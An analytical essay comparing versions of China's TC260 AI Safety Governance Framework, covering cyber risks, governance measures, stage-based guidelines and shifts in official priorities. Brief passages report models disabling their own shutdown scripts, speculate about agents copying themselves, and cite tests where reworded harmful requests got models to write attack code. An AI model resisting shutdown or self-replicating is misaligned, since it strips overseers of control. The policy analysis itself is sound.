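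CAICT's tests of the 15 coding models, published two months after version 2.0, suggest this was a serious omission. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers phrased harmful requests in more advanced ways, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk and nine as medium risk. All 15 were open-source, so better refusals would not have protected against people who removed them.

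A model that can write working code may still fail to carry out an attack. The newsletter also describes PACEbench, a set of tests in which researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions gave seven leading models more realistic targets. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse in networks with many machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. The simulated attacks that TC260 cites in 3.0 show that this conclusion soon became outdated.

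TC260 gave cyberattacks their own heading in 3.0, with three entries. The first, 2.2.3(a), covers the spread of attack capability. An attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and distribute autonomous cyber weapons. Version 1.0 already covered AI lowering the threshold for attackers. The newer concern is that the tools can circulate, so that one capable group equips many others. TC260 expects attacks to become larger, more persistent and harder to notice.

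Entry 2.2.3(b) covers cyber defences that fall behind. Many security products detect attacks by comparing activity with fixed rules or samples of known attacks. If AI can change an attack each time it fails, those rules and samples go out of date almost immediately. TC260 writes that these defences face "structural" failure, meaning that adding more rules won't be enough. It also warns that uneven AI development will upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The third entry, on agents that attack without instructions, belongs with the loss of human control.

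The first two entries lead to different conclusions about open-source models. Concern about the spread of attack capability is a reason to publish fewer powerful models, but concern about uneven defences is a reason to publish more, because an organisation without access to the best closed models can run an open one on its own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks. Which effect is larger depends on whether defenders adopt the models as quickly as attackers do, and a hospital that takes months to approve new software probably won't.

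### Crime and the manipulation of opinion

In version 1.0, TC260 treated opinion manipulation mainly as a conflict between states. Under "cognitive warfare" (3.2.3b), it listed fake news, images, audio and video, the promotion of terrorism and extremism, and interference in other countries' internal affairs. It also warned that social media bots could gain "agenda-setting power" and shape public values. The main countermeasure was research into technology for detecting AI-generated content.

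None of the published accounts of 2.0 reports a major change to this entry, which seems to have remained. Version 2.0 does add a practical use for detection. According to Jiang, its safety guidelines call for tools that identify deepfakes when government bodies publish information and when courts collect evidence. This protects particular institutions from forged material, whereas the entry in 1.0 concerned the public as a whole.

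Open-source models make opinion manipulation harder to control, as they do crime. A company that hosts a model can add a hidden mark to everything the model generates, which helps websites and fact-checkers recognise the material. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who runs an open model privately can leave the mark out or train the model to stop producing it. They could also use the model to write phishing emails or run thousands of fake accounts. Without the mark, detection tools would have to work from the content alone.

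## How did the governance measures and safety guidelines change?

Most of the ten governance measures in version 1.0 carried over into version 2.0, some in a stronger form, and no published account identifies any that were dropped. The safety guidelines changed more. Version 1.0 addressed 35 pieces of advice to four audiences, while version 2.0 arranges a similar number by stage of an AI system's life cycle. This arrangement suits a company that builds and runs its own system, but it makes responsibility less clear when several organisations share a stage.

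### The ten measures and their successors

Geopolitechs lists seven kinds of governance measures in 2.0: legal frameworks, ethical reviews, open-source and supply chain security, traceability of AI-generated content, classification and grading by sector, evaluation systems, and shared risk databases. It also mentions public awareness, complaint channels, industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. The table compares these measures, and two points from Sheehan and Singer, with those in 1.0.

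| Measure in Framework 1.0 | Reported in Framework 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered management, with testing and assessment (5.1) | Grading by sector; a safety assessment system | Strengthened, perhaps split |
| Tracing and labelling (5.2) | Traceability of AI-generated content | Kept |
| Rules on data and personal information (5.3) | Legal frameworks | Perhaps merged |
| Responsible research and ethics review (5.4) | Ethical reviews | Kept |
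| Supply chain security (5.5) | Open-source and supply chain security | Widened |
| Research on explainability (5.6) | Explainability, as a technical step | Unclear |
| Shared information and emergency response (5.7) | Shared risk databases; international exchange about threats | Strengthened |
| Training of specialists (5.8) | Nothing reported | Unclear |
| Education, self-regulation and public complaints (5.9) | The same subjects | Kept |
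| International cooperation (5.10) | The same four bodies | Kept |
| None | Legal frameworks for AI in general | New as a separate measure |

In 1.0, TC260 called only for rules on specific subjects, such as personal information and labels. Version 2.0 added a measure on AI law as a whole, but this doesn't necessarily mean that China plans a general AI law. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law a month later, it added just one article on AI. AI Safety in China describes this as part of a broader strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws.

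Sheehan and Singer find the call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" particularly notable. TC260 had already proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" in 1.0, as part of the measure on tiered management, but the subject deserves its own measure. Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere. Two laboratories that test the same model for deception may get different results because they define deception differently. In a CCTV News report that China National Radio republished, Li Yangchun, whose academy helped to draft 3.0, says that the content and settings of tests should change as the technology does, with both periodic and emergency tests throughout a system's life. Changing the tests keeps them relevant but makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

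Version 1.0 already included ethics review, but TC260 linked it to the wrong risks. The table at the end of 1.0 lists it as a measure against faults in models and algorithms, but not against any of the three ethical risks, which instead have measures such as training specialists and international cooperation. Version 2.0 lists research ethics as a separate risk, so the framework now includes a risk that ethics review clearly addresses.

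To make AI traceable, TC260 proposed in version 1.0 that AI systems serving the public carry digital certificates and that standards require explicit and implicit labels on AI output. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a caption on a video. An implicit label sits in the file's data, where software can read it. Geopolitechs reports that version 2.0 includes watermarking as a technical step and as a guideline for the operation stage, in addition to the governance measure on traceability. The overlap makes sense if developers build the marking tool, regulators set the format and operators keep it switched on. Some labelling standards were in force by October 2025, so this part of 2.0 largely supported existing duties.

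In 2.0, the supply chain measure also covers the security of open-source technology, which TC260 had only promoted in 1.0.

The measure on sharing information became more specific. In version 1.0, TC260 called for a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share risks and threats. Published accounts of version 2.0 describe a shared database but do not name an operator. The operator would have to decide who may read it, because a company may hesitate to report a flaw in its own product if competitors can see the entry, and attackers could exploit a flaw that has not been repaired. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests a role for industry associations in a CCTV News report that China National Radio republished in 2026. They could pass incident notices to customers and security companies and publish collections of cases for others to learn from.

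Measure 5.9 of version 1.0 already calls for a mechanism to handle public complaints about AI risks, and measure 5.10 names the United Nations, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the G20 and the BRICS group. Geopolitechs mistakenly presents complaint channels and work through these four bodies as advances in 2.0. Measure 5.10 also mentions Belt and Road partners, the Global South and a possible "AI safety governance alliance" to give developing countries more influence.

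The larger change in international cooperation came with 3.0. The cooperation principle in 1.0 only advocated "establishing open platforms", whereas in 3.0 TC260 names one, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed this organisation in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it again at the APEC meeting that autumn, when few details were available. According to AI Safety in China, a Chinese vice foreign minister said it could complement the UN's new AI bodies. A day after that minister spoke at a Security Council meeting, an American official at the same meeting rejected any centralised international control of AI. An organisation that China helps to design may therefore be easier to build than the UN institution proposed in 1.0, but countries that distrust China would have less reason to join.

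In 3.0, TC260 also groups the governance measures under five headings. One covers regulatory sandboxes, which have no counterpart in 1.0 or in published accounts of 2.0. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product on a limited scale while a regulator watches. TC260 writes that this gives new technology room for error and correction. The approach works best for harms that appear quickly and stay within the trial. It would reveal little about slower harms, such as students losing the ability to write over five years.

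### From four audiences to four stages

Of the 35 items in version 1.0, ten are for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public. Geopolitechs counts "over 30 measures" in version 2.0, divided among research and development, deployment, operation and use. If Geopolitechs also counted each entry separately, the total hardly changed and may have fallen.

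However, the entries have probably become longer. SESEC describes the guidelines as completely redone, with specific technical recommendations for each stage. TC260 kept the four stages in version 3.0, where the first three take up ten pages of the English text, compared with fewer than six for all 35 items in version 1.0.

Jiang describes the revision as a move from a "static list of risks" to governance of the full life cycle, which is true of the guidelines but less so of the framework as a whole. In version 1.0, TC260 had already written that risks exist at every stage from design to maintenance and had called for a "whole-process" chain of governance, but it had not arranged its advice by stage.

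Version 1.0 arranged its guidelines as if developers, providers and users were different organisations. A hospital using AI would find advice on audits, passwords, backups and human control in the section for key sectors. But a hospital that downloads a small open-source model, adapts it to its own records and runs it on its own servers is doing some of the work of all three groups. The section for key sectors did not cover testing the adapted model, because that advice was for developers. In version 2.0, the hospital can follow the guidelines for each stage of the work it does. This is an improvement, particularly because the spread of such models was one reason for the revision.

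Organising the guidelines by stage makes it harder to find a particular organisation's duties to the public. The nine items for key sectors covered an identifiable group, so a health regulator could send that page to every hospital. The titles of the four stages in 3.0 do not distinguish between a hospital and a small shop. Unless the text under them does, the hospital has to work out for itself which advice needs extra care.

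Version 2.0 keeps the older categories. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a summary for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, it assigns security responsibilities to developers, service providers and users. TC260 names the same three in a principle of 3.0. Readers therefore have to match these roles to the stages of development, deployment and use, and the two do not line up neatly. Developers are mostly responsible for development and users for use, but responsibility for deployment could fall to the company selling the system, the contractor installing it or the customer's own technical staff.

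The guidelines for the development stage are especially important because binding rules exempt some of this work. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explain in *Science* that Chinese AI regulation focuses on companies that provide services to users and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. They also suggest more caution for the most advanced models, because people could misuse open versions to cause extreme harm. For a laboratory that publishes a model without offering a service, the voluntary guidelines may therefore contain safety duties that the binding rules do not.

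### Returning to an earlier version and reporting incidents

Under guideline 6.1(f) of version 1.0, developers should manage the versions of their products and related datasets, and commercial versions should be able to revert to earlier ones "if necessary". Geopolitechs lists version rollback among the steps for research and development in 2.0. The duty's position therefore barely changed, from a section for developers to one on development.

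In version 1.0, TC260 made the developer responsible for ensuring that a system could be rolled back to an earlier version, but did not say who decides when a rollback is necessary. People usually discover that need after a system is in use. Suppose a supplier updates the software that sorts a hospital's emergency patients, and the nurses notice that it now ranks chest pain too low. The hospital knows about the problem, but the supplier has the earlier version and a contractor runs the servers. A framework organized by stage could resolve this by pairing the rollback tool in development with an instruction to use it in operation. None of the published accounts reports such a pairing.

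A rollback can also reintroduce a security flaw that the update repaired. For an AI agent, restoring the old model may not be enough, because the agent can keep a separate long-term memory. In 3.0, TC260 warns that such memory can become distorted or contaminated. An agent that has stored a false instruction could keep following it after its operator replaces the model, so the operator would need to restore the memory as well.

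Version 1.0 clearly assigned incident reporting to service providers, who should promptly tell the authorities about incidents and vulnerabilities they detect while AI systems are running (guideline 6.2(h)). In version 2.0, this duty would fit most naturally in the operation stage, although the published summaries do not mention it there. Placing it there would help to cover organisations that run their own systems and don't think of themselves as service providers. In the triage example, however, the supplier, the contractor and the hospital all take some part in operation, so each could reasonably expect one of the others to make the report.

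A week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 again named the responsible party in its practice guidelines on emergency response, which it addressed to AI service providers and which include a duty to notify regulators. AI Safety in China gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the guidelines' highest severity level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the next level.

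This made the duty more precise but possibly narrower. If triage software ranks heart attacks too low, the failure does not clearly fit any incident type in the practice guidelines, since nobody has attacked the software, no data has leaked and the output is not illegal. The general wording of version 1.0, "safety and security incidents", would have covered it.

When one company covers several stages, its responsibility to outsiders is fairly simple. A firm that trains, releases and runs a chatbot has to follow the advice for all three stages and can't blame a supplier. It only needs to decide which of its teams does what. Responsibility under the stage-based order is less clear when several companies share a single stage. In version 1.0, TC260 partly addressed this in guideline 6.2(e), which said service providers should check developers' statements of responsibility so that people could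 trace the chain of responsibility back through every model involved. Published accounts do not indicate whether version 2.0 kept this guideline.

By version 3.0, officials again put more emphasis on companies. China National Radio reports that companies bear the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. Government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. This divides responsibility between the state and industry but doesn't settle how a supplier, a contractor and a hospital should divide it among themselves.

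### Technical countermeasures for derivative risks

The emergency stop for loss of control is the only technical countermeasure that published accounts of version 2.0 clearly link to a derivative risk. The other technical countermeasures Geopolitechs lists, such as adversarial training (training a model on examples designed to mislead it) and watermarking, mainly address inherent and application risks.

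Such risks are difficult to address with technical measures, as version 1.0 shows. To counter the risk to the social order, which includes changing views of employment, TC260 proposed filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls. Neither measure would help workers whose jobs are no longer needed.

Some derivative risks have partial technical remedies. Developers can make models that use less electricity, although cheaper computing may lead people to use more of it. A study tool can give students hints before the answer. A companion app can limit long sessions, and a lender can test whether its model treats poor districts unfairly. These remedies reduce harm from individual products, even where the wider problem also needs public policy.

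Job loss is harder to reduce through product design. If one developer sells accounting software that only checks a clerk's work and a competitor sells software that does the whole job, many employers will choose the competitor's. The state could require every developer to keep a person involved, but it would lose some of the productivity that it wants from AI. Even then, one person might supervise AI doing the work of twenty former colleagues, so keeping humans in control of AI doesn't keep many of them employed.

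The more direct responses to job loss are retraining, unemployment insurance, and changes to taxes or working hours, but a cybersecurity standards committee has no power over these. The training measure in version 1.0 is for AI safety specialists, not displaced workers, and none of the governance measures that Geopolitechs lists for version 2.0 deals with work or income. Version 2.0 thus seems to identify a serious economic problem without offering a remedy. Listing job loss as a risk could still be useful if it prompts the ministries responsible for labour to prepare.

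TC260 gives derivative risks their own section of countermeasures in 3.0. It fills three of the twelve pages on countermeasures in the English text.

### Is 2.0 an "instruction manual"?

Geopolitechs contrasts a "declaration" with an "instruction manual", and one way to test this contrast is to count the guidelines an inspector could check. A generous count includes any guideline that names a document, setting or action whose existence the inspector could confirm, without judging its quality.

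Version 1.0 was already much more than a declaration, since about twenty of its 35 items pass, though another reader might count a few more or fewer. The items that pass say that service providers should publish a product's limitations and include a right to end misuse in their contracts, and that developers should produce test reports. They also say that users in key sectors should turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and record the cases in which staff reject an AI decision. Items that fail include the advice to "fully understand" a product's privacy measures and all six items for the general public, since nobody will check whether people read the terms of service.

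None of the 35 items includes a number or a deadline. Developers should test "regularly" and providers should report "promptly", so a company that tests once every three years could argue that it complies.

An inspector could confirm most of the measures that commentators cite from version 2.0. These include rollback during development, vulnerability checks on third-party tools during deployment, and logging and watermarking during operation (Geopolitechs), as well as the use of deepfake detection by government bodies and courts (Jiang). The advice to users about sensitive data and overuse is as hard to check as it was in version 1.0.

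Five checkable examples are weak evidence about the more than thirty items, since commentators naturally choose the most concrete ones. Several of the examples also had precedents. Version 1.0 already included rollback as a guideline, and TC260 had already asked developers to track flaws in outside software and to label AI output. General logging and the specific use of deepfake detection are more likely to be new. However, none of the published accounts reports that version 2.0 specifies which events to log or how long to keep the records, which engineers need to know to set up a log.

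The comparison with a manual therefore fairly describes how the drafters arranged the text, but it exaggerates how much a reader could do with the text. China National Radio makes a similar claim about version 3.0, reporting that it emphasizes practicality more than earlier versions did.

Whether companies follow the advice may depend on how easily others can check that they do. Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that a company that voluntarily follows 3.0 will earn more trust from consumers and users. This gives companies more reason to publish a product's limitations than to keep good internal test records, which customers never see.

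TC260's practice guidelines on emergency response are closer to a manual. Under the guidelines, as AI Safety in China describes them, service providers should form response teams, hold drills and keep their test libraries up to date. They should also monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. After an incident, they should carry out an audit and use the findings to revise their plans and training.

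## Do the changes show a shift in official priorities?

Chinese officials have given more political weight to the loss of human control over AI since 2024, but there is little sign that they have reordered their priorities. President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control in July 2026, ten months after Framework 2.0 made preventing it a principle. Concern about jobs has so far produced mostly statements and plans. The government still puts AI development first, and its binding rules still center on political content.

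### Six readings of version 2.0

Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun, whose commentaries accompanied version 2.0, see a shift in focus towards extreme risks and human survival. Wang also stresses that the new version pays wider attention to society. Sheehan and Singer partly agree with both points. They describe the passages on weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to consider large risks before they emerge, and they find that version 2.0 discusses work and education in more depth.

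However, Sheehan and Singer do not think the order of priorities has changed. They expect content control to remain prominent and judge that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published six weeks before version 2.0, is more critical, and argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

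The drafters attributed the revision to new technology. Wen Yuheng gives the same explanation for all three versions in an interview that China Daily published in English. Wen rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation, and says the level of protection should depend on the specific risks that appear as innovation proceeds.

Others emphasise diplomacy. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests a reason in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech. Lu argues that officials could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are close to the best in the world, China needs to engage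 with shared international worries if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Another possible explanation, which none of these commentators proposes, is the change of drafting body. The staff of an emergency response centre like CNCERT/CC might naturally be interested in stop buttons and circuit breakers, whatever the government's priorities were.

Each reading leads to a different expectation about what should have happened besides the new wording.

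| Reading of version 2.0 | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| Concern moved towards extreme risks | Leaders raise loss of control, and developers get duties to test for it |
| Concern widened to jobs and society | Ministries get tasks or money to help displaced workers |
| Priorities stayed put while the list grew | Development keeps first claim on policy and money, and binding rules still centre on content |
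| The text followed the technology | Each version adds the risks of the newest products |
| The text mainly serves diplomacy | The wording matches foreign concerns, and little changes in China |
| A new lead drafter changed the emphasis | The additions fade once TC260 takes over again |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, new technology could explain why the drafters wrote about loss of control in 2025, but it would still be unclear whether any ministry would act on it.

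### Why longer passages prove little

The framework lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them by importance. The drafters could add a paragraph on weapons without cutting anything on another subject, but priorities become visible when people have to choose. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors might have to divide them between checking whether chatbots give politically acceptable answers and testing whether agents obey a shutdown command. The regulator could not use the framework's list to make that decision. CAICT's ranking, which put loss of control fairly low, is at least relevant to that kind of choice.

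Version 2.0 also had many contributors, and people who write a text together usually find it easier to add their own subject than to delete a colleague's. The list of subjects can therefore grow even if nobody has changed their mind. A line on self-replication, for example, may reflect the interests of a single laboratory.

The amount of text added on a topic can be a misleading guide to official priorities. Chinese companies already have legal duties on politically sensitive content, so the drafters had little reason to add more about it to voluntary guidance. The shortage of new text on the subject doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing has lost interest in censorship.

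The additions are still some evidence of a shift in official priorities. An official who wants a standard on emergency stops can now cite a published text backed by the CAC. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Beijing, by working through technical details, may be giving substance to safety rhetoric that was previously mostly symbolic.

### What survived into version 3.0

Version 3.0 is the clearest early test of whether the changes reflected the particular interests of version 2.0's lead drafter, CNCERT/CC. TC260 organised the drafting of version 3.0 itself and could have dropped the fifth principle, the appendix on trustworthy AI, the derivative category and the grading criteria, but it kept them. This counts against that explanation, although the CAC guided the drafting of every version and many contributors may have stayed the same.

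Text left unchanged from version 1.0 is weak evidence of official priorities. The principle on loss of control is better evidence because TC260 rewrote it and named agents as a prominent risk. Principle 1.1 also lists threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) as reasons for prompt action, alongside threats to national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

TC260 also kept its commitment to development. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of version 1.0, puts innovation first in its list of principles. In 3.0, TC260 still calls innovative development the "first priority" (第一要务), while risk prevention remains the starting point and goal. Under Principle 1.2, timely control of risks should better protect and support innovation. On this view, safety measures are worthwhile partly because they allow development to continue,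 so it is hard to imagine TC260 recommending that China stop building more capable models.

Version 3.0 also fits the technological explanation well. Its new headings cover agents, robots and AI-driven cyberattacks, all of which had advanced quickly during the previous year. But technology doesn't fully explain the choice of subjects. Data centres already used a lot of electricity in 2024, yet version 1.0 had no entry on their electricity use.

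### Which came first, the leaders' phrases or the framework's?

Chinese officials called for human control of AI at international meetings before TC260 included an emergency stop and a call for human control at "critical stages" in version 2.0. In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. In January 2024, eight months before version 1.0, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI.

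Senior officials were also discussing AI safety more often in the months before version 2.0. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot accelerate confidently without them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding used the comparison to argue that development and safety do not conflict. *AI Safety in China #20* describes AI safety's growing place in national security planning as a notable development of early 2025.

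In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior decision-making body, held a study session on AI. In the official summary, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the session, warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. It is unclear whether he told the Politburo the same thing, because outsiders see only summaries of these sessions.

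In a June analysis of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety network, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited a recent speech by Xi as a hint that the network's members might be shaping the leadership's thinking. These experts appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

Version 2.0 then made preventing "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) a principle in September 2025. Xi used the term at another Politburo session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" as AI advances. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Premier Li had warned in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to a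 machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

The framework therefore used the phrase ten months before Xi is known to have applied it to AI. His speech also mentions "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), two categories that were already in the framework. TC260 had used the first since 2024, and the drafters of 2.0 added the second. Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed from the framework or consulted the same experts.

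For version 3.0, the borrowing went the other way, from a speech by Xi Jinping to the framework. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of the speech, lists four questions that Xi asked, beginning with how people should get along with thinking machines. Two months later, TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 that the framework sought answers to the four "questions of the times". In principle 1.5, TC260 repeated almost word for word Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

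| Idea or phrase | Earlier use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Human control as a firm limit | Li, January 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024, for key sectors; a general principle in 2.0 |
| A stop button | Zhang, July 2023 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| Loss of control of AI | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Xi, July 2026 |
| Inherent and derivative risks as a pair | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Xi, July 2026 |
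| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi, April 2025 and July 2026 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
| A global framework with broad consensus, as soon as possible | Li, July 2025; Xi, July 2026 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 |

The echoes of Xi's words in 3.0 are weak evidence of what TC260's experts think, since Chinese officials routinely repeat a leader's words. The wording of 2.0 is more informative because its drafters made loss of control a principle before Xi is known to have used that phrase about AI. The April session had, however, already put monitoring and emergency response on the agenda. Xi's later speech made the concern harder for officials to ignore. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in the DigiChina forum that companies interpret such speeches as policy guidance and may benefit from following them.

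It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati points out that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts the speech proves concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. An essay published a day earlier in the party's main theoretical journal suggested a broader meaning that included preserving human judgment. Sheehan and Singer note that, for the party, AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A Chinese leader could therefore worry about loss of control without fearing that AI might cause human extinction.

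The order of points in Xi's speech gives some support to both sides of the argument about priorities. Of his four main points, openness and innovation came first and safety second, but Lu notes that safety used to appear near the bottom of leaders' remarks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from May 2026, one speaker similarly says that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

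### The AI+ plan and the policy on agents

About three weeks before version 2.0 came out, the State Council issued a much more authoritative document, its August 2025 opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout society. The preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance by the think tank CAICT, describes the result as a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to new uses, which encourage more innovation. It adds that industry can sustain high-quality growth only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel, which presents safety as a way to sustain growth rather than a reason to slow it.

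A policy on AI agents illustrates this approach. The CAC issued it on 8 May 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the policy's stated purpose is to implement the AI+ opinions and promote the "standardized application, innovation, and development of agents". It covers fields from manufacturing and finance to courts and public security.

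Some of the policy's safety provisions closely resemble the concerns of version 2.0. Under the policy, developers should distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. Users should keep the "ultimate decision-making authority" over what agents do autonomously. For example, a shopping agent could be free to compare prices, but have to ask before placing an order and never be allowed to change the user's bank password. The policy also warns about addiction and emotional dependence among minors and older people.

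The policy describes a narrower kind of control than humanity's control over advanced AI. For example, a user who can cancel an agent's order still has no say in how developers train the next model. The policy mentions "loss of operational control" once, in a list with data poisoning, privacy leaks and software flaws. Geopolitechs concludes that catastrophic risk is not central to the policy and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

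The requirements also depend on where people use an agent. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office software, they will rely mostly on companies' own assessments and industry rules. This makes sense if the main danger is a wrong medical decision or a bad loan, but an agent could start copying itself from an ordinary office computer.

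Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider such scenarios overstated because they depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit its computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. The argument is strong as long as the agent can't change those limits. Four months later, in version 3.0, TC260 cited reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, so shutdown, at least, is less reliable than these experts assume.

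The policy lists safety first among its principles, ahead of innovation and application, although the document as a whole promotes the use of agents. This is another reason not to read too much into the order of a document's principles.

### Binding rules and planned legislation

Binding rules are better evidence of official priorities than nonbinding ones because they create costs for companies and work for officials. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a finding in the *Cambridge Forum on AI* that content safety is the concern common to China's binding AI regulations. The agent policy, though not a law, continues this focus by requiring agents to respect "mainstream societal values".

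Of the subjects that 2.0 added, emotional dependence is the most likely to have become a legal priority, because of the 2026 measures on human-like AI. AI Safety in China treats the Cybersecurity Law amendment mainly as a signal of commitment to both development and safety. Work on grading and agent standards continues, and AI Safety in China reports that TC260's 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards. Those standards could eventually include firm requirements on human control.

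A general AI law would be a more important test of official priorities. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft has appeared. At the legislature's annual session in 2026, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up its research on legislation in AI and other fields.

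According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said on 3 November 2026 that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). It would also improve laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical rules for the full life cycle of AI.

The life-cycle approach matches the arrangement of the guidelines in 2.0 but doesn't show which risks the law would prioritise. The law could require developers to test advanced models for resistance to shutdown, or it could mainly organise existing rules on content and data and settle who owns what. Wang announced the plans at a press conference on the new Five-Year Plan, and the NDRC's main job is economic development. Caixin's short report does not mention loss of control or jobs. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety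 rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press coverage, presents the standards partly as protection against AI escaping human control and adds that the government plans to monitor job losses and protect affected workers.

If that is accurate, the jobs warning in 2.0 may be starting to affect policy. Premier Li also listed labour disruption as one of AI's dangers in June 2026, although the foreign ministry's summary of Xi's July speech does not mention employment. But monitoring is an early and inexpensive step, and retraining or income support for displaced workers would be stronger evidence. So far the digest describes no specific programme.

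### Money and enforcement

The reported figures suggest that public money goes mainly to development. Caixin headlines from October 2026 mention a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, which had already invested in several projects, and 800 billion yuan of policy financing for fields including AI and the digital economy. The published accounts contain no comparable total for safety, although Concordia AI listed AI safety funding among its subjects that month.

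These figures exaggerate the difference in priority because chip factories and data centres are expensive, while a good testing team mostly needs skilled people and access to models. Some safety spending is also inside company and ministry budgets. A better comparison would be the share of each developer's computing power that goes to safety research, but none of the reports gives it.

Official testing plans are more direct evidence of priorities. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks and six main dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not a separate dimension, though tests of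 value alignment might include it. The industry ministry is separate from the CAC, so the project mostly shows that the emphasis in 2.0 has not spread evenly through the government.

The CAC's own priorities may have shifted further. On 10 September 2026, four days before the release of version 3.0, Concordia AI published a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology.

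Enforcement is harder to judge. Translators at Georgetown University, introducing the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard for generative AI services, doubt that its stricter measures are easy to enforce while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Support for voluntary commitments has been mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them in slightly stronger form in July 2025, while the drafters of version 2.0 were preparing their warnings about open-source models.

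Those warnings have not ended official support for open models, and Xi encouraged open source in the July 2026 speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees his support as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns, partly because popular open models make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Schaefer still expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. New export controls followed in October 2026, but Concordia AI wrote in its headline about them that they did not mean the end of open models.

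### Is the framework for Chinese agencies or foreign governments?

Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 is written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. If they are right, it is more likely to lead to rules and to reflect what Chinese officials and experts think, rather than the image China wants to present to foreign governments.

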